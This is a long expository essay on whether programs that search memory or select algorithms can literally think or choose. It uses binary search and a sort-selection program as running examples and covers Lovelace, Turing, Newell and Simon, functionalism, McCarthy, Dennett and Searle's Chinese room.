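# Whether a computer that searches memory or selects software can be said to think or choose

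## What it means for a program to search memory or select software

A phone searches its memory for a contact when its owner types a few letters, and an operating system selects which program will open a file. When a person recalls a name, we say that she is thinking, and when she settles on one method over another, we say that she chose it. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since at least the middle of the twentieth century over whether such words are literally true of computers or only a convenient way of talking about electronics. Many who think they can be literally true rely on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever material fills that role. The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, rejected the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, which he named "strong AI".

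People arguing about "computers" in general often switch between very different machines, so it helps to consider two specific programs, both short enough to follow line by line.

### Two small programs

The first program finds a name in an alphabetical list of 1,000 names. The list sits in the computer's memory, a row of numbered slots, and the instructions are these:

1. Set *low* to 1 and *high* to 1,000.
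2. If *low* is greater than *high*, print "not in the list" and stop.
3. Set *middle* to the position halfway between *low* and *high*, rounding down.
4. Compare the wanted name with the name at *middle*. If they match, print *middle* and stop. If the wanted name comes earlier in the alphabet, set *high* to *middle* − 1; if later, set *low* to *middle* + 1. Go back to line 2.

Suppose the wanted name, Novak, is at position 625. The machine compares it with the name at position 500 and finds that it comes later, so *low* becomes 501. The next middle is 750, and Novak comes earlier, so *high* becomes 749. The middle is now 625, and the names match on the third comparison. Other names can take longer. Each comparison leaves at most half of the remaining names, so the 1,000 shrink to at most 500, 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1, and a tenth comparison checks the last. Programmers call this method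 binary search. In *Elementary Sorts*, a set of lecture slides from Princeton University, Sedgewick and Wayne prove that it takes at most 1 + log2(n) comparisons for a list of n items, where log2(n) is the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1. For 1,000 names the formula gives 10.97, and the number of comparisons must be whole, so the limit is ten.

The second program sorts a list using either insertion sort or quicksort. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each into its place among those already sorted. Princeton University's web page *Elementary Sorts* says that people often sort bridge hands this way, and that the method makes about n²/4 comparisons on average for a randomly ordered list of n different items. Quicksort picks an item at random, moves everything that should come before it to its left and everything that should come after it to its right, then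 repeats the process on each part. Suppose the programmer has supplied 2n·log2(n) as a rough estimate of the comparisons quicksort makes (a better estimate would work as well for this example). The program counts the items, computes both formulas and runs the routine with the smaller result.

With 8 items, the numbers are 16 for insertion sort and 48 for quicksort, and the program runs insertion sort. With 1,000 items, they are 250,000 and about 19,900, and it runs quicksort. It switches to quicksort at 44 items.

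Both formulas depend only on n. If the program is given 1,000 items that are already in order, insertion sort would finish after 999 comparisons, the best case on the Princeton page. The program still runs quicksort, because none of its instructions check the order of the list before the routine starts. Someone who thinks the program chooses can call this a poor choice, while someone who thinks it doesn't will say that the formulas alone determine which routine runs.

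### Where the mental words come in

The word "search" is not in any of the four instructions. It names the whole loop by its purpose. Engineers call the slots "memory", and this way of speaking is older than electronic computers. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an abstract computing machine that could "effectively remember" symbols it had "seen". Turing put quotation marks around "seen" but not around "remember", as the passage is reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Larry Hauser's article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

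The instructions include "compare", but a programmer has to define it in more detail before a machine can carry it out. Computers store letters as numbers, 65 for A, 66 for B and so on. In Sedgewick and Wayne's code, comparing two words returns a negative number if the first comes before the second, zero if they are equal, and a positive number if the first comes after the second. The sorting code needs no other information about the words. Their slides illustrate this with a dialogue in which someone who speaks no Japanese can sort a list of Japanese names by asking another person which of two names comes first.

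In the second program, "select" means to perform a conditional jump. The computer compares two numbers and continues from one instruction if the first is smaller, or from another if it is not.

One can describe the same machine as searching a list, comparing numbers, or switching a great many transistors on and off. According to an essay in The New Atlantis that is mostly hostile to the idea that minds are programs, these descriptions are equally correct. If that is right, "it is only switches" does not refute "it is searching", since both can be true. But the essay also includes an example that shows a difference between the levels. A person who followed only the lowest-level instructions might work out that she was sorting something and still be unable to tell whether it was books or addresses. The highest-level description includes a purpose, which came from whoever designed or uses the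 program.

### Program, execution and intentionality

A program is a finite set of instructions that determines what a machine does next, given its present state and input. The machine follows these instructions even when a bug makes them differ from what the programmer intended. Sedgewick and Wayne mention that the first binary search was published in 1946 and the first one without a bug in 1962, and that someone found an error in the version supplied with Java as late as 2006.

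A computer executes a program when it goes through the physical states that the program's instructions prescribe, and would go through the states they prescribe for other inputs if given those inputs. A strip of paper printed with "500, 750, 625" lists the same positions that the computer checks when it searches for Novak. But if someone wanted Abbott, near the start of the alphabet, the strip would read the same, whereas the computer would go from 500 to 250. Hauser (1994), in *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, relies on this difference. He says that which program a computer is running depends on its internal states, down to whether it is switched on and which disk is in it, and that the program supports expectations about what the computer would do if things were different. Execution in this sense is a fact about the machine that doesn't depend on an observer.

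The definition does not specify what material must run the program. Electronics can execute a binary search, and so can a person with a pencil, though very slowly. Searle cites the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who showed in detail how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and small stones. Functionalists can readily accept that the material can vary this much, but Searle thinks it refutes strong AI.

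His reason depends on intentionality, by which Searle means the "aboutness" of some mental states. These states are about a thing, or about some way the world is or might be. Despite its name, intentionality has no special connection with intending to do something. A belief that Novak has moved to Prague is about Novak and Prague, and a wish to telephone her is about her. A vague anxiety with no object is a mental state without intentionality.

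For the people who typed in the list, the entry in slot 625 is certainly about Novak. But if every name were replaced with a part number and the order stayed the same, each of the ten possible comparisons would come out as before. Nothing in the program's steps ties the entries to people rather than spare parts. Searle's opponents have several answers to this, and some of them deny that a single slot or step is the right place to look for what an entry is about.

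### Literal and as-if descriptions

Someone who says that a clerk searched the files is making a literal ascription of a mental word. Saying that water running downhill is "ingeniously seeking the line of least resistance", an example of Searle's that Hauser quotes, is an as-if ascription. It means only that the water behaves as if it were looking for a way down. Both kinds of ascription can be useful and can help a listener predict what will happen, but only a literal one commits the speaker to the clerk or the water having a mental state.

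Searle treats all mental talk about computers as metaphor, like saying that water tries to reach the bottom of a hill. We also say that an automatic door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell, and that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature. He argues that we talk this way because tools are extensions of our purposes, so we attribute our own intentionality to them.

Hauser thinks the line between literal and figurative descriptions falls elsewhere. He compares saying that DOS, the operating system of early personal computers, recognised the print command with saying that it erased his files because it hated him. Only the remark about hatred strikes us as a figure of speech. Hauser also applies a principle that Searle himself had stated on another subject, that whoever claims an expression is ambiguous has to prove it. Searle would therefore have to prove any claim that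 "recognise" means one thing when applied to people and another when applied to machines.

Hauser is right that we hear a difference between the two remarks, and a theory that treats them exactly alike needs to explain it. But an expression can stop sounding figurative merely because people use it every day, as "the leg of a table" has. In the encyclopedia article, he observes that even people who deny that machines think still say that computers detect key presses and search for available devices. This is good evidence about how people talk, but the same caution applies. Searle's explanation in terms of tools and purposes is no stronger as evidence against the literal reading, since explaining why people say something doesn't settle whether it is true.

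### Written rules and trained weights

In both of the small programs, somebody wrote every rule that leads from the input to the output. A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, instead turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds these with a very large set of other numbers called weights. This gives a score to every word or part of a word that might come next. The program picks one of the more likely candidates, adds it to the text and starts again.

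The model's weights begin as more or less random numbers. A training program runs the model on existing text, measures how far its scores were from the word that came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. In later stages, engineers adjust the weights further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Engineers write the code that trains and runs the model, but nobody writes a rule that a question about the capital of France gets the answer "Paris", and no slot holds that answer the way slot 625 holds Novak.

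A language model is still a program in the sense given above, because the running code and the weights together fix what the machine does next. The random element in picking a word changes this little, because even randomised procedures are deterministic in practice, as the essay in The New Atlantis remarks, and the random numbers normally come from a further computation. So "it merely executes a program" is as true of a language model as of the binary search, but "it merely follows rules that somebody wrote for the purpose" is true only of the binary search. These complaints are separate arguments, though some people combine them, and the second has become much weaker since trained systems became common.

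Software agents mix the two kinds of code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook for graduate students, describes such an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code wrapped around the model. The harness composes the model's input, calls outside tools, keeps track of what has happened and repeats the cycle without a person steering each step. An agent of this kind, given a list to sort, may issue a command that runs quicksort even though no line of code anywhere compares n²/4 with 2n·log2(n).

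### Four questions in one

"Can a machine think or choose?" contains at least four questions, and an answer to one of them does not dictate the others.

The first program seems obviously to find Novak, but there is disagreement over whether a machine performs such tasks at all. According to the essay in The New Atlantis, it is only partly correct to say that a computer does arithmetic, because as a physical object it no more calculates than a falling ball does physics. The arithmetic appears only when we read the computer's states through a code we devised. Hauser takes Searle to be committed to a similar view, that adding machines do not add. Searle's own wording in 1980 was milder. He granted his desk adding machine "calculating capacities" but denied it intentionality, which suggests that a machine can perform the task without a mind.

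Even if a machine can recall a name or select a method, it remains a question whether doing so amounts to thinking or choosing. These are cognitive functions, tasks that count as mental when a person does them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes two founders of artificial intelligence, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who described the field's aim as making machines do what would be called intelligent, or would require intelligence, in a human being. The article points out that such definitions leave open whether the same act still indicates intelligence when a machine does it. Insertion sort illustrates the difficulty, because a card player and a computer can go through the same steps in the same order. Either the steps are enough for thinking, or the player contributes something the computer lacks, which then has to be identified.

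People who deny that a computer thinks when it searches memory usually say that it lacks consciousness. This objection depends on what "thinking" means. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, distinguishes a sense that includes awareness of one's surroundings and feelings from a sense that means learning, planning and solving problems, which may or may not be conscious. Human recall often seems unconscious. A name comes to mind, and the person has no idea what steps produced it. If that still counts as thinking, a lack of awareness during the search cannot by itself rule out the computer, although one might reply that the person must be conscious of the name once it comes to mind.

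People could be wrong about fool's gold because there is a fact about what gold is, which chemists discovered. According to the encyclopedia article, there is no such scientific agreement about thought. There may be a fact about thought that nobody has discovered yet, or, once we know every fact about the circuits and the behaviour, we may only have to decide how far to stretch the word. Searle's critics told him that whether something understands is in many cases a matter for decision. He agreed but said this made no difference, because there are also clear cases: he understands English, and his adding machine understands nothing. His reply works for computers only if they are clear cases too, which his critics dispute.

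## Lovelace, Turing and functionalism: the case that a program could think

In the 1830s the mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer with wheels and punched cards, but he never finished building it. Ada Lovelace published notes on the design in 1843, and in Note G she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever "we know how to order it to perform". She added that it could follow a mathematical analysis but could not anticipate mathematical truths.

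People have quoted this against thinking machines ever since, usually without the rest of the notes, where the engine is more capable than the remark suggests. Lovelace pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out beforehand, provided that somebody knew the series of operations. So she expected it to produce numbers that no human had ever calculated. Her plan for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on the earlier ones, includes a conditional jump. The engine does a subtraction that gives either zero or a positive number. If the answer is zero, it stores the finished result and can go on to the next Bernoulli number. If the answer is positive, it continues with the present one.

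She also wrote, in Note D, that almost every calculation allows many different orders of operations, and that one essential aim is to choose the order that takes the least time. She seems to have assumed that a person would make this choice before feeding in the cards. Her objection therefore allows that a machine can search and select. It implies only that any cleverness in the search belongs to the person who wrote the instructions. Binary search fits this well, since a person came up with the idea of halving the list.

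### Turing's test

A century later, Turing (1950) answered Lovelace and eight other objections in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He opened with the question "Can machines think?" but replaced it with a game within a paragraph. He argued that defining "machine" and "think" by ordinary usage would mean answering the question with an opinion poll, which is absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper the two players are a machine and a man, which is closer to how people now describe the test.

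Turing admitted that the game might be unfair to machines, because a machine could do something that deserves to be called thinking but is quite unlike what a person does. He called this a very strong objection, and his only answer was that it need not trouble us if a machine can play well. The test can therefore give us a reason to say that a machine thinks, but no reason to say that it doesn't. The binary search fails at once because it cannot answer an interrogator's questions, but this leaves open whether it thinks when it finds Novak.

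The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that anything thinks is to be that thing. With other people, we follow a polite convention that everyone thinks instead of applying this standard. Turing's reply works against someone who demands certainty, but it works less well against someone who says he has a reason to believe that other people have feelings, because they are built like him, and no such reason to believe it of a machine.

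Turing also noticed that people stop being impressed by what a machine does once they learn how it does it, because the mechanical method strikes them as "really rather base". He compared the mind to an onion. Each time we can explain an operation mechanically, we decide that it isn't the real mind and peel it off, and we may end up with nothing inside. He did not claim that this argument was convincing, and it isn't, but it does raise a fair question. If someone denies that the binary search thinks because it has only four short instructions, would they say the same about human recall if its steps were written out?

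### Turing's answers to Lovelace

Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had described the machine she knew and had not proved a limit on all machines. He added that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states, and that the Analytical Engine was, in design, a digital computer. So if any machine of this type can originate something, a large and fast enough Analytical Engine could have done so too. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that a machine of this type can originate anything.

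A popular variant of the objection is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing said that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought the objection rested on the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences, and that this assumption leads people to see no merit in merely working consequences out.

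Turing was right that people don't automatically know everything that follows from the facts they have. The person who typed in the 1,000 names doesn't thereby know that Novak is at position 625. But surprise is a poor measure of originality, because it depends on what the observer happens to know, and dice surprise people too. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. Nobody would call that program original, yet he defied anybody to predict its answers by studying earlier ones.

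Turing's better answer concerns learning. He expected a program that could play the game to need about a billion digits. He could write about a thousand a day, and he reckoned that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years could finish it (they would write about 1.1 billion digits if they took no days off). He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it. A reward signal would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment signal would make it less likely. The teacher would also give orders in a symbolic language, because rewards and punishments alone carry very little information. Turing had tried this on one machine and taught it a few things, though he didn't regard the experiment as really successful.

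Turing argued that a machine can learn even though its basic rules stay fixed and are supposed to determine how it will react whatever happens to it. He explained that learning changes other, more temporary rules. The machine's teacher will often have little idea of what is going on inside it, so Turing found it strange to say that it can only do what we know how to order it to do.

This weakens Lovelace's wording, because nobody who trains a language model knows how to order it, rule by rule, to give a particular answer. Her defenders can correctly reply that people still wrote the learning procedure and picked the lessons. But people also pick a child's lessons, and Turing asked who could be certain that his own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching.

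One of Turing's examples closely resembles the program that selects a sorting method. At each stage of an argument, a reasoning machine has many permissible next steps, and Turing thought the choice among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one. He suggested guiding the machine with further rules, such as never using a method once another has been proved quicker. People might supply some of these rules, and the machine might form others by generalising from experience. In the sorting program, the programmer supplied both formulas. If the program instead timed both routines on thousands of lists and used the results to set the switching point, perhaps at 30 items rather than 44, it would be a small learning machine of the kind Turing had in mind.

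### What Turing predicted

Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He considered the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he believed that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

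Turing's prediction about words seems to conflict with his opening paragraph. If a poll taken in 1950 could not settle whether machines think, neither could one taken in 2000. He may have believed that the only thing to find out was which way of talking is more useful. In that case, the change he expected would be a decision to extend the meaning of a word rather than the discovery of a fact. An agreed usage in 2000 would in any case have been compatible with either a decision or a discovery.

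People continued to dispute that machines could think. In *Will AI Succeed?*, the computer scientist and philosopher Rapaport (2022) quotes Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, as saying in 1995, "We need not talk about computers thinking in the future tense". Simon said they had been thinking for 35 years. His wording suggests he still expected disagreement, five years before the date by which Turing had predicted that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

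### The Logic Theorist

Simon had helped write one of the first programs about which anyone made such a claim. The Logic Theorist, which he wrote with Allen Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw, proved theorems in propositional logic, the logic of "not", "or" and "if ... then". According to Rapaport, they wrote it by observing how people prove such theorems, and it was shown at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name.

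The theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program held the axioms in its memory and worked backwards from the formula that it had to prove, using these methods:

- **Substitution.** Look for an axiom or earlier theorem that turns into the wanted formula when other expressions replace its letters.
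- **Detachment.** To prove B, look for a known theorem "if A then B", and try to prove A.
- **Chaining.** To prove "if A then C", look for a known theorem "if A then B", and try to prove "if B then C".

Theorem 2.01 of *Principia* is "if p implies not-p, then not-p". One of the axioms is "if (p or p), then p". Replacing p with not-p gives "if (not-p or not-p), then not-p". *Principia* defines "A implies B" as "not-A or B", so "not-p or not-p" is another way of writing "p implies not-p", which completes the proof.

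Most theorems need more steps. Detachment and chaining each replace one problem with another, and there are usually several known theorems to try, so the number of possibilities multiplies with each step. A program could in principle generate every possible proof in order of length until it reached the right one, but the number of proofs grows so fast that this is practical only for the shortest proofs. The Logic Theorist relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that save a lot of work but sometimes miss the answer. For instance, it compared the shape of the formula it was trying to prove with the shapes of the stored theorems and tried only the similar ones. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*, and its proof of theorem 2.85 was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's.

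Newell and Simon considered this kind of search to be thinking because they believed that people do the same. Someone with a hard problem can't examine every possibility and has no formula for the answer, so she tries promising steps and abandons those that lead nowhere. Newell and Simon had students talk aloud while solving logic problems, and compared the transcripts with the steps of a later program, the General Problem Solver. Where the two matched, they thought the program explained what the student was doing. By 1976 they had generalized this into the hypothesis that a system that works with symbols solves problems intelligently by heuristic search.

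The transcripts are evidence, but only about the thinking that people can put into words as they go. There is also a gap between simulating a process and going through it. In the passage that Rapaport quotes, Simon moves in two sentences from computers that "simulate" human thinking to computers that think. Rapaport tries to close the gap with the example of a computer programmed to compose in the style of Bach. He says it really writes music, good or bad, rather than simulating the writing of music. Likewise, the Logic Theorist's proof of theorem 2.01 is a real proof. But a slide rule also gives real answers, and a sceptic can accept the proof and still deny that any thinking produced it.

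Newell and Simon's argument doesn't extend easily to the binary search, so someone can hold that heuristic search is thinking and that looking up Novak is not. In a sorted list of 1,000 names, ten comparisons are always enough, and the program never has to judge which direction is promising or when to abandon one. The answer is also in the list from the start, whereas the Logic Theorist had to construct formulas that nobody had stored.

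### Functionalism and a small machine table

If a student and a computer can go through the same process, the process can't consist in anything found only in brains. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam developed this idea into a theory of what mental states are. He also took part in a dispute over whether robots could have minds, in *Robots* (Putnam, 1964).

Functionalists hold that a mental state is the kind of state it is solely because of its causal relations to sensory inputs, behaviour and other mental states. Pain, roughly, is the state that injury causes and that causes wincing, worry and a wish for it to stop. Behaviourists, who tried to define mental states by behaviour alone, had trouble because one mental state can prevent another from showing. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) gives the example of someone who thinks you are thick-headed but is too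 polite to say so. Functionalists can allow for this because their definitions include other mental states, such as the wish to be polite.

Turing described a machine small enough to illustrate this type of definition. Its wheel has three positions and clicks round to the next one every second, unless someone holds it still with a lever. A lamp lights when the wheel is in one of these positions. The following machine table, a list of what the machine does in each state, describes it completely.

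| Present state | Next state, wheel free | Next state, wheel held | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | off |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | off |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | on |

Suppose the wheel starts in state 1 and runs free for two seconds, passing to state 2 and then to state 3, where the lamp lights. Someone then holds the lever for a second, and the wheel stays in state 3 with the lamp on. When the lever is released, the wheel returns to state 1 and the lamp goes out.

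The lamp alone doesn't tell us whether the machine is in state 1 or state 2, because it is off in both. The difference is that from state 2 the next free click lights the lamp, while from state 1 it takes two. This makes it possible to define state 2 without mentioning a wheel. A thing is in state 2 if it has three states, X, Y and Z, such that:

- when the thing is free, X leads to Y, Y leads to Z, and Z leads back to X;
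- when something holds it, each state leads to itself;
- the lamp is on in Z and off in X and Y;
- the thing is now in Y.

A functionalist definition of pain would have the same form. It would have a letter for every mental state in the theory, perhaps thousands, and injuries, sounds, words and movements would replace the lever and the lamp.

### Multiple realization

Since the definition mentions no wheel, other things can satisfy it. An electronic circuit could be in state 2, and so could three people passing a hat round a table with a lamp beside one of them. Philosophers call this multiple realization, and it supplies the main argument for functionalism:

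1. Creatures with very different nervous systems, such as people and octopuses, can be in pain.
2. If pain were one particular kind of brain state, only creatures with that kind of brain state could be in pain.
3. So pain is not one particular kind of brain state. What these creatures share is a state that plays the same role.
4. A computer could have a state that plays this role, and so a computer could be in pain. The same goes for believing and remembering.

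Turing had argued similarly that electricity can't be what matters, although people attached importance to the fact that brains and modern computers are both electrical. His reasons were that Babbage's engine would have been entirely mechanical and that all digital computers are in a sense equivalent. Simon had his family and some students carry out the steps of a real program, the Logic Theorist, by hand before it ran on a computer. Each person held a card for one part of the program.

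Steps 1 and 2 count heavily against identifying pain with one kind of human brain state. The second half of step 3 is less secure, because octopuses have nerve cells, and the creatures that feel pain may share some physical property that circuits lack. Rapaport quotes a more extreme story, about visitors from space who impress us with their mathematics and poetry and turn out to contain nothing but a swirl of gases. Most people will probably agree that such visitors think, because of the poetry. The story therefore relies on behaviour as evidence of thought, as Turing's game does, and anyone who rejects that evidence for computers can reject it here.

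Step 4 is only the claim that a computer could have the right kind of state. Whether a given program has one depends on how the program works. Some philosophers also accept that roles define our mental words, but not that the role is the mental state. David Lewis and David Armstrong identified human pain with whatever brain state fills pain's role in humans, and on their view something quite different might fill it in a Martian.

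In a 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 33% accepted or leaned towards functionalism, more than favoured any other theory of mind. Its best-known opponents, Searle in his Chinese room argument and Ned Block in other thought experiments, describe systems that seem to fill all the functional roles of a mind without having one.

### One function on its own

The binary search has a machine table. In the state where *low* is 501 and *high* is 749, for example, it checks position 625 next. But so does the wheel with the lamp have a machine table, and functionalists count a state as mental only if it plays the role that a mental state plays.

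What a person does after recalling a fact depends on what else is in her mind. Someone asks where Novak lives, and a friend of Novak's recalls that it is Prague. If the friend wants to visit, she looks up trains. If they have quarrelled, she may pretend not to know, and if she doubts her memory, she checks an old letter. The program prints 625 and stops. It has no desires that the result could help satisfy, and no other beliefs that could make it doubt the result. So although functionalism is the theory most favourable to thinking machines, it doesn't imply that a computer thinks whenever it searches its memory.

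Defining recall by input and output alone leaves out the relations to other mental states that distinguished functionalism from behaviourism. Under that definition, a program that takes a name and returns the matching entry easily qualifies, but a vending machine that delivers whatever is in slot B4 comes close to qualifying too.

The verdict also depends on where a functionalist gets the roles. Putnam's version takes them from the machine table of a whole creature, so a single routine does not qualify. Lewis took them from common sense, which connects remembering with having learnt something and believing it, so the routine does not qualify here either. Psychofunctionalists, among them Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, take the roles from scientific psychology and are likely to be stricter than either. For example, people often recall a name faster if they have just heard it, but the binary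 search takes the same number of steps to find Novak each time.

The version most favourable to the program is homuncular functionalism, which Daniel Dennett developed and William Lycan defended. They explain a mind as a team of parts, each with a simpler job than the whole, and explain each part as a team of still simpler parts, until the jobs are so simple that a nerve cell or a switch can do them. In a strong form of this view, the parts at every level have genuine mental properties, though these are more meagre in simpler parts. A memory search could plausibly be one of these parts. It is less clear whether a search running alone would have such properties. One could argue that it would because it does the same job as before, or object that its job in a team depends partly on what the other parts do with the result.

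On the stricter versions of functionalism, whether the search counts as recall depends on what surrounds the loop. Suppose a programmer puts the same four instructions inside a large program that keeps a diary, runs errands, and telephones Novak when an errand concerns her. The program now combines the search result with stored facts and aims, so the loop's role is much closer to that of recall in a person. A functionalist would have some reason to say that the large program recalls Novak's entry, but still no reason to say that the loop does.

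### McCarthy's thermostat

McCarthy didn't accept that a machine needs a large set of mental states before it can have any. He proposed to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, and he refused to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities". In his view, ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

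McCarthy's best-known example is a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even beliefs about its own beliefs. He admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs or goals to a thermostat to understand it, and that he defended doing so partly to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy.

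Talk of beliefs is more useful for larger systems. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was too cold. The cause was a stuck valve, and neither thermostat was mistaken. He said that people who repair computer operating systems often reason this way. If the system won't run someone's program, they might guess that it believes the program has just run, or that the user's quota is exhausted. They can test such guesses with surprisingly little knowledge of the code.

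The method works for the binary search too. After its first two comparisons, the program believes that Novak is between positions 501 and 749, if she is in the list. If line 4 had "*middle* − 2" instead of "*middle* − 1", a search for the name at position 749 would check 500 and then 750, set *high* to 748, and miss the name. Saying that the program wrongly believes the name can't be at 749 describes this fault accurately and shows the programmer where to look.

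McCarthy applied the same approach to choice. He suggested that a machine does X freely if it would not have done X had it believed "I shouldn't do X now" instead of "I should do X now". In the sorting program, the result of comparing the two formulas serves as this belief. With 1,000 items the program "believes" that it should run quicksort, and it would have run insertion sort if the comparison had come out the other way. So it acts freely by this definition, if we accept ascribing the belief to it. McCarthy distinguished whether an action is free within a given theory of the machine's beliefs from whether to adopt that theory. The first is a technical question, while people can still argue about the second. He thought praise and blame would require a good deal more.

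### The intentional stance and the charge of cheapness

Dennett had published a similar proposal in 1971. We can predict a chess-playing computer's moves from its wiring, from its program, or by asking what a sensible player with its information about the board would do to win. He called this last method the intentional stance, and it is usually the only practical one for someone playing against the machine. McCarthy agreed with much of this but thought Dennett too generous to the chess programs of the time. He said they had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, which was why they played so badly.

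An obvious objection is that both men's accounts attribute beliefs to too many things. If we assume that a lectern believes it is in the best place in the world and wants to stay there, we can always correctly predict that it won't move. In 1980 Searle argued that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs, while thermostats and adding machines don't. He concluded that any theory implying that thermostats have beliefs is false.

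Dennett raised the lectern example himself and answered it. Ascribing beliefs to a chess computer lets us predict a great deal that we couldn't otherwise, but ascribing them to a lectern adds nothing to our predictions. McCarthy similarly required the most economical ascription that accounts for what a thing does. A stone does nothing, so that means ascribing no beliefs to it. Complexity doesn't matter on this view. McCarthy noted that a car is more complex than a thermostat, but it is hard to find any beliefs or goals to ascribe to it.

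These replies deal with lecterns, stones and cars, but they don't answer Searle's complaint, which was about thermostats. The two men simply accepted the conclusion about thermostats that he found absurd. In 1983 McCarthy compared leaving out such easy cases to starting the number system at two because nobody needs to count nothing or a single thing. The comparison assumes that a thermostat's belief and a person's belong on one scale, as one and two do, which Searle denies. McCarthy also conceded that a thermostat doesn't understand the concept "too cold", and that the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language, not the thermostat's. Searle could take that as an admission that the belief exists only in our description.

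Tying belief to usefulness raises a further difficulty. McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs all concern the limits of our knowledge and our speed of calculation. Someone who could follow every step of the binary search as it happened would gain nothing by saying that it believes anything. But it would be strange if whether a program has beliefs depended on how quickly its observers can calculate. McCarthy at least treated people and machines alike, since he accepted that mental descriptions are perhaps never logically required, even for human beings.

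McCarthy's own work suggests a better answer. He observed that thermostats measure temperature in many different ways, but the beliefs we ascribe to them vary less than the mechanisms do. Similarly, a binary search run on a telephone and one that a clerk does with a pencil have almost nothing physical in common, but after two comparisons both have narrowed the name to positions 501 to 749, and both will check position 625 next. Dennett argued along these lines that someone who predicted the world particle by particle would miss a pattern that is really there. That seems right, and it means that the description is more than a convenience for observers who can't track every particle. It doesn't yet show that the pattern is a belief, because a sceptic can accept this whole account of the search and still say that only the clerk knows she is looking for a person.

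## Searle's Chinese room and the replies to it

A clerk who looks up Novak knows that the name belongs to a person. Searle argued that a machine could not come to know this by running a program. His test case was software that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale University wrote in the 1970s. It answered questions about short stories, including questions whose answers the text did not state.

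In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant. It arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. If someone asks whether he ate the hamburger, most people will say no, although the story never mentions him eating or not eating it. Schank's program could give the same answer because its memory held a "script", an outline of a typical restaurant visit in which the customer orders, eats, pays and leaves, with branches for visits that go wrong. The program matched the story's sentences to steps in the script, which it then used to fill in what the story left out.

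According to *The Chinese Room Argument*, an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schank said in 1978 that the program understood in the sense that it could build a linked causal chain representing what happened in each story. Searle attacked the stronger claims that the machine literally understands the story, as a person does, and that its program explains how people understand stories. He added in a note that Schank did not necessarily hold either claim.

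### Inside the room

Searle tests a theory of the mind by imagining that his own mind works the way the theory describes. So he imagines running the program himself. He sits in a locked room, knows no Chinese, and can't tell Chinese writing from meaningless squiggles. The people outside then do the following:

1. They pass in a large batch of Chinese writing, which they call the script.
2. They pass in another batch, which they call the story, with rules in English for connecting its symbols to those in the script. He can follow the rules by recognising the symbols' shapes.
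3. They pass in a last batch, which they call the questions, with more rules for handing back symbols of certain shapes. They call what he hands back the answers, and they call the rules the program.

Nobody tells Searle any of these names. After a while he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that his answers look exactly like those of a native Chinese speaker. The people outside also send him English stories and questions about them, which he answers in the ordinary way, and they find both sets of answers equally good. But Searle thinks it obvious that he understands the English stories and doesn't understand a word of the Chinese ones. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the Chinese stories either.

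Searle was more cautious about whether the program explains human understanding. He admitted he had not shown that people understand English without running a program in their heads. He said only that nobody had given any reason to believe they run one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy condenses the story into a short argument. If strong AI is true, some program makes anything that runs it understand Chinese. Searle could run any such program and still not understand Chinese, so strong AI is false.

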